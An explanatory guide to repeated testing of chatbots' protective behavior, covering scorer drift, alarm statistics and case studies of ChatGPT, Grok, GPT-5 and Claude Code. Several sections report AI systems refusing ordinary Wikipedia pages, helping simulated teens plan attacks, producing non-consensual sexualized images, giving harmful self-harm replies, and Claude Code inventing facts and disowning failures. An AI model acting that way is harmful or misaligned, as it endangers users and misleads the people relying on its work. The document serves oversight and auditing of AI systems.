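An investigator testing through the API should keep the model name, temperature, system prompt, reasoning setting and maximum length constant. Nepal and colleagues used no system prompt, a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 5,000 tokens per reply, so their results apply only to the API.

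Apps are harder to control. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, note that most major chatbots now have memory features that carry information about the user between conversations. With memory on, a test account's 50th suicidal message may get a different reply than its first did. The investigator should turn memory off, start a new conversation each time, and keep the subscription plan, country, language and stated age the same. Several accounts are better than one, because the provider may be trying a new version on only some users or may treat an account full of crisis messages differently. Each wave should also run at the same hours of the day.

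### Freeze the scoring

Reading hundreds of replies every week is slow, so investigators often have another language model score them. If that scoring model changes, the results can show a trend that isn't real.

Suppose that one in ten of a chatbot's replies offers nothing beyond "talk to someone you trust". In March the scoring model counts these replies as referrals, and the measured referral rate is 90%. In May, after an update by its provider, the scoring model counts only referrals to professional services, and the measured rate falls to 80%. With 200 replies per wave, the fall would be statistically significant even though the chatbot's behavior had not changed.

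It is hard to predict which way an updated scorer will err. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same machine learning proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was stricter on specially constructed test cases, but the difference was much smaller and uncertain on ordinary proposals. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it still wrote a relevant explanation for each one. It could still list the proposals' defects, which is another reason to ask for specific facts instead of an overall rating.

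Specialized scoring tools change too. Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic a text is, was long common in research. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the models in the HELM benchmark with an updated version of the service and got a different ranking. The service will stop working after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so nobody will be able to extend a series of its scores after that date. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for other research that relies on such tools.

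OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which flags harmful text, provides an example of scorer drift. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the endpoint on the same 3,774 Wikipedia entries. The version the paper dates to July 2024 flagged 12 entries, and the version run in June 2025 flagged 90. Anyone using the endpoint to score a chatbot's replies could have reported a sevenfold rise in harmful text even if the replies had not changed.

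Human raters can also become stricter or more lenient over time, so they are not a complete solution. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of replies from unchanged models. The share of votes rating both replies as bad rose significantly for 17 of 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.4 percentage points a month. Subtracting the monthly trend in votes on other unchanged models reduced the average rise to 0.19 points.

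The easiest protection is to save every reply and rescore the old ones whenever the scorer changes. In the example above, rescoring would lower March's rate to 80% as well, and the false trend would disappear. Running an open-weight scoring model on the investigator's own computer prevents unannounced updates to the scorer. A text search for the crisis line's number doesn't need a model, but it misses replies that describe the service without giving the number.

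Investigators who use a commercial scorer can include anchors, a fixed set of old replies that people have already labeled. The scorer grades some of them in every wave, and because the anchors never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the scorer. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this by switching the scorer from one Gemini model to another, and the method correctly identified the scorer as the cause in all 60 runs. When the anchors and the main results shift at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the change to the scorer, so a real decline in the chatbot could go unnoticed until someone rescored the replies. The anchors should include plenty of ordinary replies, because Zhang and Yang's results for Gemma show that constructed cases can exaggerate a shift.

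### Set the schedule and the alarm in advance

Monthly waves can miss a protection that disappears for ten days. Weekly waves reduce that risk but raise more false alarms. If nothing changes all year and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 independent tests is

$$1-0.95^{52}\approx 0.93$$

The Bonferroni correction would lower the cutoff for each test from 0.05 to about 0.001. This would keep the risk of any false alarm during the year below 5%, but detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 436 replies per wave instead of 199.

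Another option is to keep the 5% cutoff and treat an alarm only as a reason to run a second wave within days. If the baseline is large enough that its own error hardly matters, the chance of a false alarm in both waves is 0.25%, or about 12% over a year. Requiring two alarms also makes the test less sensitive. If each wave has an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

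An investigator who tracks many behaviors in the same wave faces a similar problem, for which *evalci* offers two corrections. Both sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 behaviors, Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This limits the chance of any false alarm, which suits a claim that a journalist intends to publish. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more permissive. It finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th p-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/20, and counts that p-value and all smaller ones as alarms. This limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which is enough for screening before a closer test.

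With a standard test, checking after every new reply causes more false alarms than checking weekly. Li found that such a test, repeated on a rolling window each time new data arrived, raised false alarms in 75% of the series in which nothing had changed. Sequential tests avoid this problem.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed one for behavior. It uses the same betting idea as Stability Monitor, but bets on scores for a chosen behavior. Each prompt goes to the old and the new model, and a scoring function gives the replies scores *b* and *b′* between 0 and 1. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier replies which scores have become rarer. The gambler's wealth *W* starts at 1 and changes with each pair of replies:

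$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

The test raises an alarm when *W* reaches 20, which happens at most 5% of the time if the behavior has not changed by more than the tolerance ε.

A simplified version replaces the network with a fixed bet and sets ε to zero. In this version, φ is 0.2 for a reply with a referral and −0.2 for one without. Wealth grows by 40% when only the old reply has a referral, shrinks by 40% when only the new one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the referral rate is still 90%, gains and losses are equally likely. If it has fallen to 80%, 18% of pairs produce a gain and 8% produce a loss, and wealth typically reaches 20 after roughly 150 pairs. A larger fall would trigger the alarm sooner.

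The tolerance is useful because providers make small changes all the time. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set it to the difference produced by changing only the sampling settings of an open model. They then retrained the model on unrelated tasks, and the test still detected the resulting increase in toxic replies. In another experiment, with no tolerance, they removed the safety training from three open models to varying degrees. With up to 2,000 replies, the test detected even the least altered versions of one model, Llama 3, almost 80% of the time, and its false-alarm rate on unchanged models stayed below 5%.

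To use this test on a commercial chatbot, the investigator has to store hundreds or thousands of baseline replies at the start, because each new reply needs an old one to compare it with and the old model may no longer be available. Each baseline reply should be used only once. The test can also miss a change that affects only a few rare prompts, and its results depend on the scorer. Richter and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API, which won't be available after 2026, so nobody will be able to repeat those experiments exactly after that.

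The investigator should publish a dated plan or deposit it with a third party before the first wave. Zhang and Yang locked their prompts, code and analysis before each stage and logged 17 later amendments. If the method has to change partway through, the investigator can run the old and new versions side by side for a few waves to see how much of any difference in results comes from the method.

### A full example: AI Watchman

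Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman to track which subjects AI models refuse to handle. They chose 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and 20 that Chinese censors often suppress. They matched each topic with up to ten Wikipedia pages, for a total of 3,121, and fixed the version of every page so that later edits wouldn't affect the results. The system monitored GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek's chat model and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. It prompted the three chat models to repeat each page and searched their replies for phrases such as "I can't repeat". DeepSeek's model received the pages in both English and Chinese.

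In summer 2025, average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. Dai and colleagues singled out two sudden rises that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of September 2, as Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%.

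The rise in refusals on abortion comes from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The stated reason was that they contained dangerous procedural details and dosages. Two refusals are weak evidence when a test covers hundreds of topics and runs each page only once per wave. If each page that GPT-5 normally repeats had a 1% chance of being refused in any one run, and each topic had ten pages, then in each wave about two of the 421 topics would reach a refusal rate of 20% or more by chance. A 1% rate is plausible because GPT-5 gave inconsistent results on 62 pages across the waves.

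To account for chance, Dai and colleagues ran four pages 100 more times each, apparently all on GPT-4.1. That model's abortion refusals rose to 30% about a week after GPT-5's rose.

| Page | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | 100 |
| "Abortion" | 88 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" (control) | 0 |

The reruns make it very unlikely that GPT-4.1's refusals were flukes. GPT-4.1 refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the reruns but not in the regular waves, which shows how much a single run can miss. But the reruns can't show when the change happened, because nobody had run the same pages 100 times in August. If GPT-4.1 had already been refusing "Abortion" 88% of the time, an earlier single run would have had a 12% chance of recording no refusal. Dai and colleagues concluded that abortion-related refusals had probably increased. That is reasonable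 for GPT-4.1, but the reruns add little to the evidence about GPT-5.

The Israel rise is harder to attribute to chance. It involved up to four additional pages on one topic, and neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint became stricter on the same texts. But the baseline is weak, because the August 18 wave covered only 2,650 of the usual 3,774 entries (a page counts once for each of its topics). The researchers had also changed their method three days earlier. GPT-4.1 often refused pages because of their length, and from August 15 the system cut those pages to 19,000 characters and tried again.

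Both measurements in the Israel comparison came after this change, so the new rule probably did not cause the rise. But it made earlier results unsuitable as a baseline, which left only one incomplete wave for comparison. Length was still the stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals, so some of the additional refusals may have had more to do with long pages than with Israel. Equally long pages on uncontroversial subjects would have been a useful control.

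Metaxa, one of AI Watchman's creators, has since described the results more cautiously. Metaxa and Engler write that refusals on Israel "may have" increased substantially, and that GPT-5's abortion refusals returned to their earlier level after a week. A brief policy change would produce such a temporary rise, but so would two samples that happened to contain unusually many refusals. Metaxa and Engler add that the data cannot prove what caused either rise.

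Comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 required an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases for GPT-5, which often offered a summary or an edited version without openly refusing. The published rates leave out such replies unless they contain a listed phrase, so GPT-5's lower rate than GPT-4.1's may partly reflect a different way of declining.

Cost explains much of the design. One wave cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, and Dai and colleagues estimated that weekly waves of all the chat models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year. Repeating every prompt enough times to measure how much the responses vary could cost a hundred times as much. But an investigator who cares about one topic can repeat only the prompts on that topic. At the same prices, sending ten abortion pages to GPT-5 20 times each would cost about $8 to $11 per wave. Doing this every week from the start, alongside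 the broad single-run screen, would have provided the August baseline that the reruns lacked.

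## What repeated tests of protective behavior have found

Published tests of protective behavior make three kinds of comparison. Repeating a test on one named model can show that the provider changed it. Comparing an older model with its successor shows what users gained or lost in the upgrade. Testing a promised fix shows whether the provider made it. The best-known results come from comparing successive models, although news reports often present them as evidence that one product got worse.

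### Medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often AI models' replies include a warning that the model is not a doctor. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines and 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, then sent each item to the models three times through the API. They counted a reply only if it contained a statement like "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and did not count replies that only told the user to see a doctor.

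Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the language model released in 2022, 12.4% from models released in 2023, 7.5% from those released in 2024 and 0.97% from those released in 2025. The researchers ran every test between February 27 and April 12, 2025, and the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as OpenAI was serving it in 2025. They could therefore show that newer models gave fewer disclaimers than older ones, but not when ChatGPT or any other product stopped giving them to its users.

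The yearly averages also combine models from different companies. The 2024 average covers nine models, and one of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, accounts for 6.4 of the 7.5 percentage points. The other eight average about 1.3%. Tracking each company separately is fairer, and the rate still falls in every case.

| Company | Disclaimer rate on medical questions, older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3%, GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, GPT-4.5 0% |
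| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8% |
| xAI | Grok Beta 6%, Grok 3 0% |

For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second number does not match their own results for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers on images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them on 3.1% of skin photographs and none of the other image types. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. Averaging the four models over the three image types gives about 10.4%, roughly half the 2023 rate. On chest X-rays, Gemini's rate rose from 54.1% in version 1.5 Flash to 68.8% in 2.0 Flash.

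The GPT-4o results come closest to a retest of one named model. On mammograms, the May 2024 version gave disclaimers 11.7% of the time, the August version 1.7%, and the November version never. An API customer could conclude that most of the drop happened between the May and August versions, but a ChatGPT user couldn't, because the app may behave differently from the API.

When MIT Technology Review asked about the findings in July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to say whether they had reduced disclaimers on purpose. OpenAI pointed to its terms of service, and Anthropic said it trains Claude to be cautious about medical claims.

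How much protection users lost is debatable. Sharma and colleagues argue that models sound authoritative even when they are wrong, so people need reminding that no clinician has checked the answer. They found that models with better diagnostic accuracy on images tended to give fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64), but accurate models still make mistakes, and people may be least likely to question a model that is usually right. Some of the older warnings also reflected how serious a case was. GPT-4 Turbo included a disclaimer for 34% of all mammograms but 52% of the most suspicious ones.

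On text questions, though, the old disclaimers were poorly matched to risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached them to 80.7% of its answers about mental health, 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about medication safety, where an error can be fatal. Warnings that appear too often may also lose their effect. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 messages about ADHD, though the clinicians involved said none of the messages needed one. The group worried that teenagers would stop reading such referrals before they needed one.

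The disclaimer study documents the near-disappearance of one kind of sentence, such as "I am not a doctor," from text answers. That sentence doesn't tell a worried person what to do next. "Go to an emergency room now" does, yet it would score zero in the study. Finding out whether patients became less safe would require scoring whether the models still recognize emergencies and send people to the right place.

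### GPT-4o, GPT-5 and self-harm

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, has tested ChatGPT several times. For its 2025 report *Fake Friend*, researchers posed as three 13-year-olds in the app and also sent the API prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. According to CommBox's *Fake friend*, a summary of the report, 638 of 1,200 API replies (53%) were harmful.

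After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the center sent it and GPT-4o 120 prompts each. Quinn reported in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that 63 of GPT-5's replies (53%) were harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%). GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its replies, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

The difference in harmful replies is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse. It comes to 11 replies, and a test that treats all 240 as independent gives a p-value of about 0.16. An earlier result from the center makes the evidence look weaker still. The center reused the questions from *Fake Friend*, according to the notes in Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026). Those questions had already produced a 53% rate of harmful replies before GPT-5 existed. Two tests of the older generation therefore differed by as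 much as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did, perhaps because of a different model version, different settings or stricter scoring.

The rise in invitations to keep talking is far too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is also uncertain. In the earlier API test, 47% of the harmful replies included follow-up suggestions. In the later one, GPT-4o invited further conversation in about 11 of all its replies, so at most about 21% of its 52 harmful replies did so. The center may have changed its definition of these invitations between the two tests.

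OpenAI objected that the center had tested the API, which lacks some of the app's safeguards, and had missed an update to GPT-5 in early October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a retest of that model, with scores for the August 15 and October 3 versions on the same categories. Higher scores mean safer replies.

| Category | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
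| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

This comparison, of a type that outsiders most need but rarely make, shows how much a model can change in seven weeks while keeping its name. But OpenAI chose the prompts, and it cautioned that the error rates do not represent average use. The scores are also only a partial answer to the center. The biggest gain was in mental health, where OpenAI had focused on psychosis and mania because it was already addressing suicide and self-harm separately. The gain was only about 0.06 on self-harm intent, which is closer to what the center tested.

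The center has since returned to testing the app. For CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin held two conversations with ChatGPT-5, then reported the harmful replies through OpenAI's European complaint form. Using the app partly answers OpenAI's objection about the API, but two conversations are too few to estimate how often ChatGPT-5 gives harmful replies.

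A larger check of OpenAI's promises followed in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children were harmful, and simple tricks for getting around the safeguards raised this to 82%. ChatGPT also failed to notify parents in almost all cases in which it had promised to. (The article calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm, but it is evidently the same one, because it claims the *Fake Friend* research as its own.)

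The figures of 43%, 53% and 41% would show that ChatGPT got worse and then recovered only if the center had kept its prompts, accounts and scoring the same. The comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 used the API, while parental notifications exist only in the app, so at least part of the newest test was run in the app. The 2026 result supports the narrower claim that safeguards OpenAI had advertised often failed when tested.

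### Ten chatbots and a promised fix

In late 2025 the center and CNN tested whether ten chatbots would help someone plan a violent attack. Their researchers posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and hinted at a motive before asking for practical help. They ran each scenario twice on each chatbot and collected 720 answers, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*.

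Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their answers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives rates of 100% for Perplexity and 97% for Meta AI. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half of the time, and only Claude consistently tried to dissuade the user, doing so in 76% of its answers. Two tries per combination are too few to show much about any one scenario, but with about 72 answers per chatbot, a gap as large as the one between Meta AI and Claude is not due to chance.

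The companies replied that the results were already out of date. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Meta had taken steps to fix the problem, and that Google and OpenAI had introduced new models since the test. A rerun would show whether the companies were right. About 72 messages per chatbot would be enough to clearly detect a fall from 97% to 50%, but nobody appears to have published a rerun by early December 2026.

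*Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes a later test in which investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got around the safeguards of four major platforms. The investigators used different scenarios, so their results cannot confirm or refute the companies' replies. Google's and OpenAI's reply about newer models is weaker than Meta's, because a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Meta said it had fixed the specific problem, which an outsider could easily have checked.

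### Press retests of Grok

Reporters have tested Grok more persistently. In September 2025 The New York Times compared how successive versions answered 41 political questions written by NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. By July 11, after xAI had made several rounds of changes, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right and the answers to about a third had moved to the left. Because the questions stayed the same, the reporters could see that xAI's changes had also moved answers in a direction Elon Musk had not asked for. Political slant is not a protective behavior, but the same method would also work for testing one.

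In January 2026, after users flooded X with sexualized pictures of real people, X announced restrictions on what Grok would produce. Nine Reuters reporters then uploaded photographs of themselves and each other, asked Grok to sexualize them, and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28.

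These results clearly show that the restrictions were not stopping such images, but not that Grok had improved by the end of the month. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the p-value is about 0.10, and the second batch did not exactly repeat the first. Reuters said it could not tell whether the fall reflected a change by xAI. The company replied to Reuters' questions with a stock message, "Legacy Media Lies".

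The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualized images on the same scale, although the chatbot still made them in private. Someone who checked only the public account would have concluded that xAI had fully fixed the problem. Common Sense Media assessed Grok at around the same time and found it poor at identifying users under 18, according to *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’*. Later testers can use that assessment as a baseline for minors.

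### ChatGPT for Teens

The most informative outside retest so far is Common Sense Media's October 2026 study of ChatGPT. The group first tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts from July 13 to August 17. On August 18, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, promising stronger protections for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media ran the same prompts again from August 25 to September 28, sending more than 4,000 in total across both rounds. Before scoring began, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of the 390 mental health messages called for a crisis resource.

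On accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, the share of those 201 replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%.

| Topic | Named a hotline before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

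The overall fall amounts to about 20 replies. Treating the replies as independent gives a p-value of about 0.03, which somewhat overstates the evidence because many messages belonged to the same conversation. The results by topic are more striking. Hotlines almost vanished from replies about depression and became common in replies about substance use, and random variation would rarely produce both changes. Tracking only the overall rate would have missed most of these changes.

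It is harder to say whether teenagers were less protected overall. Referrals to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%, and urgent wording such as "right now" or "call 911" fell from 88% to 78%. Before the launch, nearly all replies contained a question, often a check on whether the user was in danger, but only 13% did afterward. But the share of replies telling the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, and the share offering any hotline or medical referral barely changed, from 77% to 74%. The clinicians often judged the newer replies sound.

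Replies had also become about half as long. A general instruction to be brief could therefore have led ChatGPT to leave out hotlines and questions without anyone at OpenAI deciding to remove them, though it would not explain the increase for substance use. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Testers also sent 990 prompts from one 13-year-old's account before the launch and 450 from a separate one afterward, with memory switched on, so ChatGPT had different histories to draw on. The group did not measure how well its scorers agreed with each other.

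OpenAI disputed the result, saying that larger-scale data showed more hotline resources displayed to under-18 users during the period (Fried 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both statements could be true, because the number of hotline displays can rise while the share of messages that receive one falls. For example, if 1,000 teenagers' messages needed a hotline in July and 33% got one, there would be 330 displays. If 2,000 needed one in September, after the school year began, and 23% got one, there would be 460. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the share of messages needing a hotline that received one.

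The group also tested the promise that ChatGPT would alert a linked parent when a teenager seemed to be at high risk. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI told the Associated Press that most of this testing might have ended before the parental controls became active.

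According to Common Sense Media, OpenAI said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and later added this to its help pages. The group checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The delay can explain the missing alerts only on the accounts linked for less than three hours. Reporting the results for each set of accounts separately would have made the finding much harder to dismiss. Four alerts did arrive in the longer rounds of testing, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure.

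Common Sense Media and OpenAI both have an interest in the results. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's safety, but it also receives funding from OpenAI, as ABC News noted, and it let OpenAI review a draft for factual errors. The group warns against using its earlier assessment, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), as a third data point because it has changed its tests since then.

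### Standing trackers

Tests published on a schedule should make it easier to date a change than occasional reports do. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots every month for a year on false claims in the news. It put ten claims to each chatbot, each worded in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone trying to spread the falsehood. In August 2025 the chatbots repeated the claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

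The disappearance of refusals looks like an industry-wide loss of protective behavior, and the spread of web search in chatbots probably explains part of it. But NewsGuard picks new claims as the news changes, so a rise from one month to the next may mean only that the latest falsehoods were more convincing. Each chatbot gets only 30 questions, so a single answer moves its score by more than three points. AI Watchman kept its texts fixed, which made its refusal rates easier to compare over time.

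Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its "Frontier Hazard Tracker" in December 2026. It compares how often different companies' AI agents cheat on tasks, which helps a customer choose between models. To reveal a change in a single model, Gray Swan would have to run the same scenarios on it again and publish both results.

### What testers rarely cover

Repeated tests have rarely covered long conversations, where OpenAI admits its safeguards can weaken. The disclaimer study and the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 both scored replies to separate prompts. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) ran a multi-turn audit of four chatbots, in both the app and the API, that later testers could repeat. Common Sense Media held hour-long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but only after ChatGPT for Teens launched, so the results show how the alerts performed but not whether they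 had changed.

Tests on minors' accounts usually rely on a birth date typed in at registration, so they miss teenagers who claim to be adults. Common Sense Media tried to cover this group by sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, with testers saying explicitly that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved these accounts into the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test may have stopped too early. Repeating the test over a month would rule out that explanation.

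These tests used almost no languages other than English. Common Sense Media ran all its tests from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's European accounts were in Ireland. A provider could weaken a crisis referral in Spanish or Polish without affecting any of the results above. A small set of translated prompts would help if native speakers checked the wording and the scorers knew the local crisis lines.

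The simplest test, sending the same prompts to the same product every month, is also the rarest. Better Internet for Kids recorded that the Center for Countering Digital Hate planned to test GPT-6 as well, but a test timed to a new model cannot detect a change made between releases. Quinn also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company would relax most of ChatGPT's mental health restrictions. Anyone who had been running the center's 120 prompts in the app every month could have measured the effects of the early October update and then of the relaxed restrictions.

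## Using customers' own logs as evidence

Outside testers rarely repeat a test often enough to catch a change made between two model releases. A business that uses a model all day can keep a daily record of the model's behavior by saving its prompts and the responses. Journalists don't have these logs and can't easily get them, because the logs contain the business's code, contracts or customer data.

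### What a customer can record

Logs of real work show whether the model still does the job the customer pays for, but they are hard to compare over time because the work changes too. If a team repairs old code in February and writes new programs in March, the model will behave differently even if the provider changes nothing.

Repeating a fixed set of tasks keeps changes in a customer's workload from being mistaken for changes in the model. A software firm could pick 20 finished jobs, restore the code to its state before each one, and have the model redo them every morning, scoring the results with the firm's own automated tests. Ten days would give the roughly 200 runs needed to detect a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%, if the runs were independent.

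The customer can also save the requests. Claude Code normally runs on the customer's computer and sends its system prompt and settings to Anthropic's API from there. The saved copies would show a new sentence in the prompt on the day it was first used, before anyone had measured an effect.

Customers have to start recording early because Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Anthropic added an option to log full requests and replies only on April 16 of that year. Before then, customers needed a proxy, a program that copies traffic between the tool and the API.

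When comparing dates, the customer should take the dividing line from somewhere other than the results, such as the provider's release notes.

### 6,852 sessions

In early April 2026, a user complained on Claude Code's GitHub page that the tool could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. The account belonged to Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. The logs behind the attached analysis came from the programmer Ben Vanik, who had Claude write the report and posted it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), though the press treated the analysis as Laurenzo's.

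The logs covered 6,852 sessions between January 30 and April 1. They contained 234,760 tool calls, in which Claude reads or edits a file or runs a command, and 17,871 thinking blocks, in which it reasons before acting.

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | March 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |
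| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Vanik had also written a "stop hook", a script that ran whenever Claude tried to finish. It searched Claude's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" or "known limitation" and, if it found one, made Claude keep working. The hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before.

The report's explanation was that Claude had begun to think less. Anthropic had been hiding the text of the thinking blocks, but each block still carried a signature, a coded string. In 7,146 blocks where the text was visible, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.97, so signature length could be used to estimate the length of the hidden text. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 600 in March.

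The measures vary a lot in quality. The stop hook's zero count for the earlier period is very weak evidence, because Vanik added each phrase to the script only after Claude had said something like it, so the script couldn't have detected those phrases earlier. He could have searched the old transcripts for them. The report does give one similar count for both periods. The number of times Vanik had to correct Claude for disowning a failure rose only from 6 to 13.

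The number of reads per edit is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on visible thinking or on a script written halfway through. But the baseline is only about 1,160 edits, working back from the percentages, compared with about 15,000 in the later period. Vanik's work had also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and in early March he scaled up to between five and more than ten at a time across ten projects.

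SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, pools logs from coding tools. Its Claude Code logs contain about 64,000 reads and 37,000 edits, or 1.7 reads per edit. Vanik's "degraded" ratio of 2.0 is higher than that, so it looks less alarming, and the earlier ratio of 6.6 looks unusual, although other people's projects may need less reading.

Some of the report's figures are also inconsistent. It gives a total of 173 stop-hook violations, but its daily counts sum to 176 and its category counts to 149. It lists 5,608 prompts for February but only 1,498 API requests, although a prompt normally causes at least one. The February logs were therefore probably incomplete, and the reported 80-fold rise in requests in March is not reliable. A customer who has a model write the analysis should recompute the figures before publishing them.

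### Anthropic's explanations

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News. He said that hiding the thinking text affected only the display, not the thinking itself. Claude might have concluded that the thinking was missing because the transcripts it read left out the text. He named two other changes that could have mattered. Opus 4.6 launched on February 9 with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort, a setting for how much the model reasons, from high to medium.

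Users replied with the identifiers of their bad sessions. About five hours after the first message, bcherny reported that he had read five of the transcripts. Those sessions had used high effort throughout, so the new default wasn't the cause. But on the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, it had done no reasoning. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested switching it off. One user said this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results.

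Five transcripts changed Anthropic's account more in an afternoon than Vanik's quarter of a million tool calls had. With a transcript, Cherny could look up what the servers had done on a particular turn, which he couldn't do with a ratio. In its April 23 postmortem, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes and likewise credited users who had sent feedback from inside the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples.

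| Live | Change | Ended | Duration | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default effort lowered from high to medium | April 7 | 34 days | Dialog in the product, changelog entry |
| March 26 | Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, and then by mistake on every later turn | April 10 | 15 days | None in the changelog |
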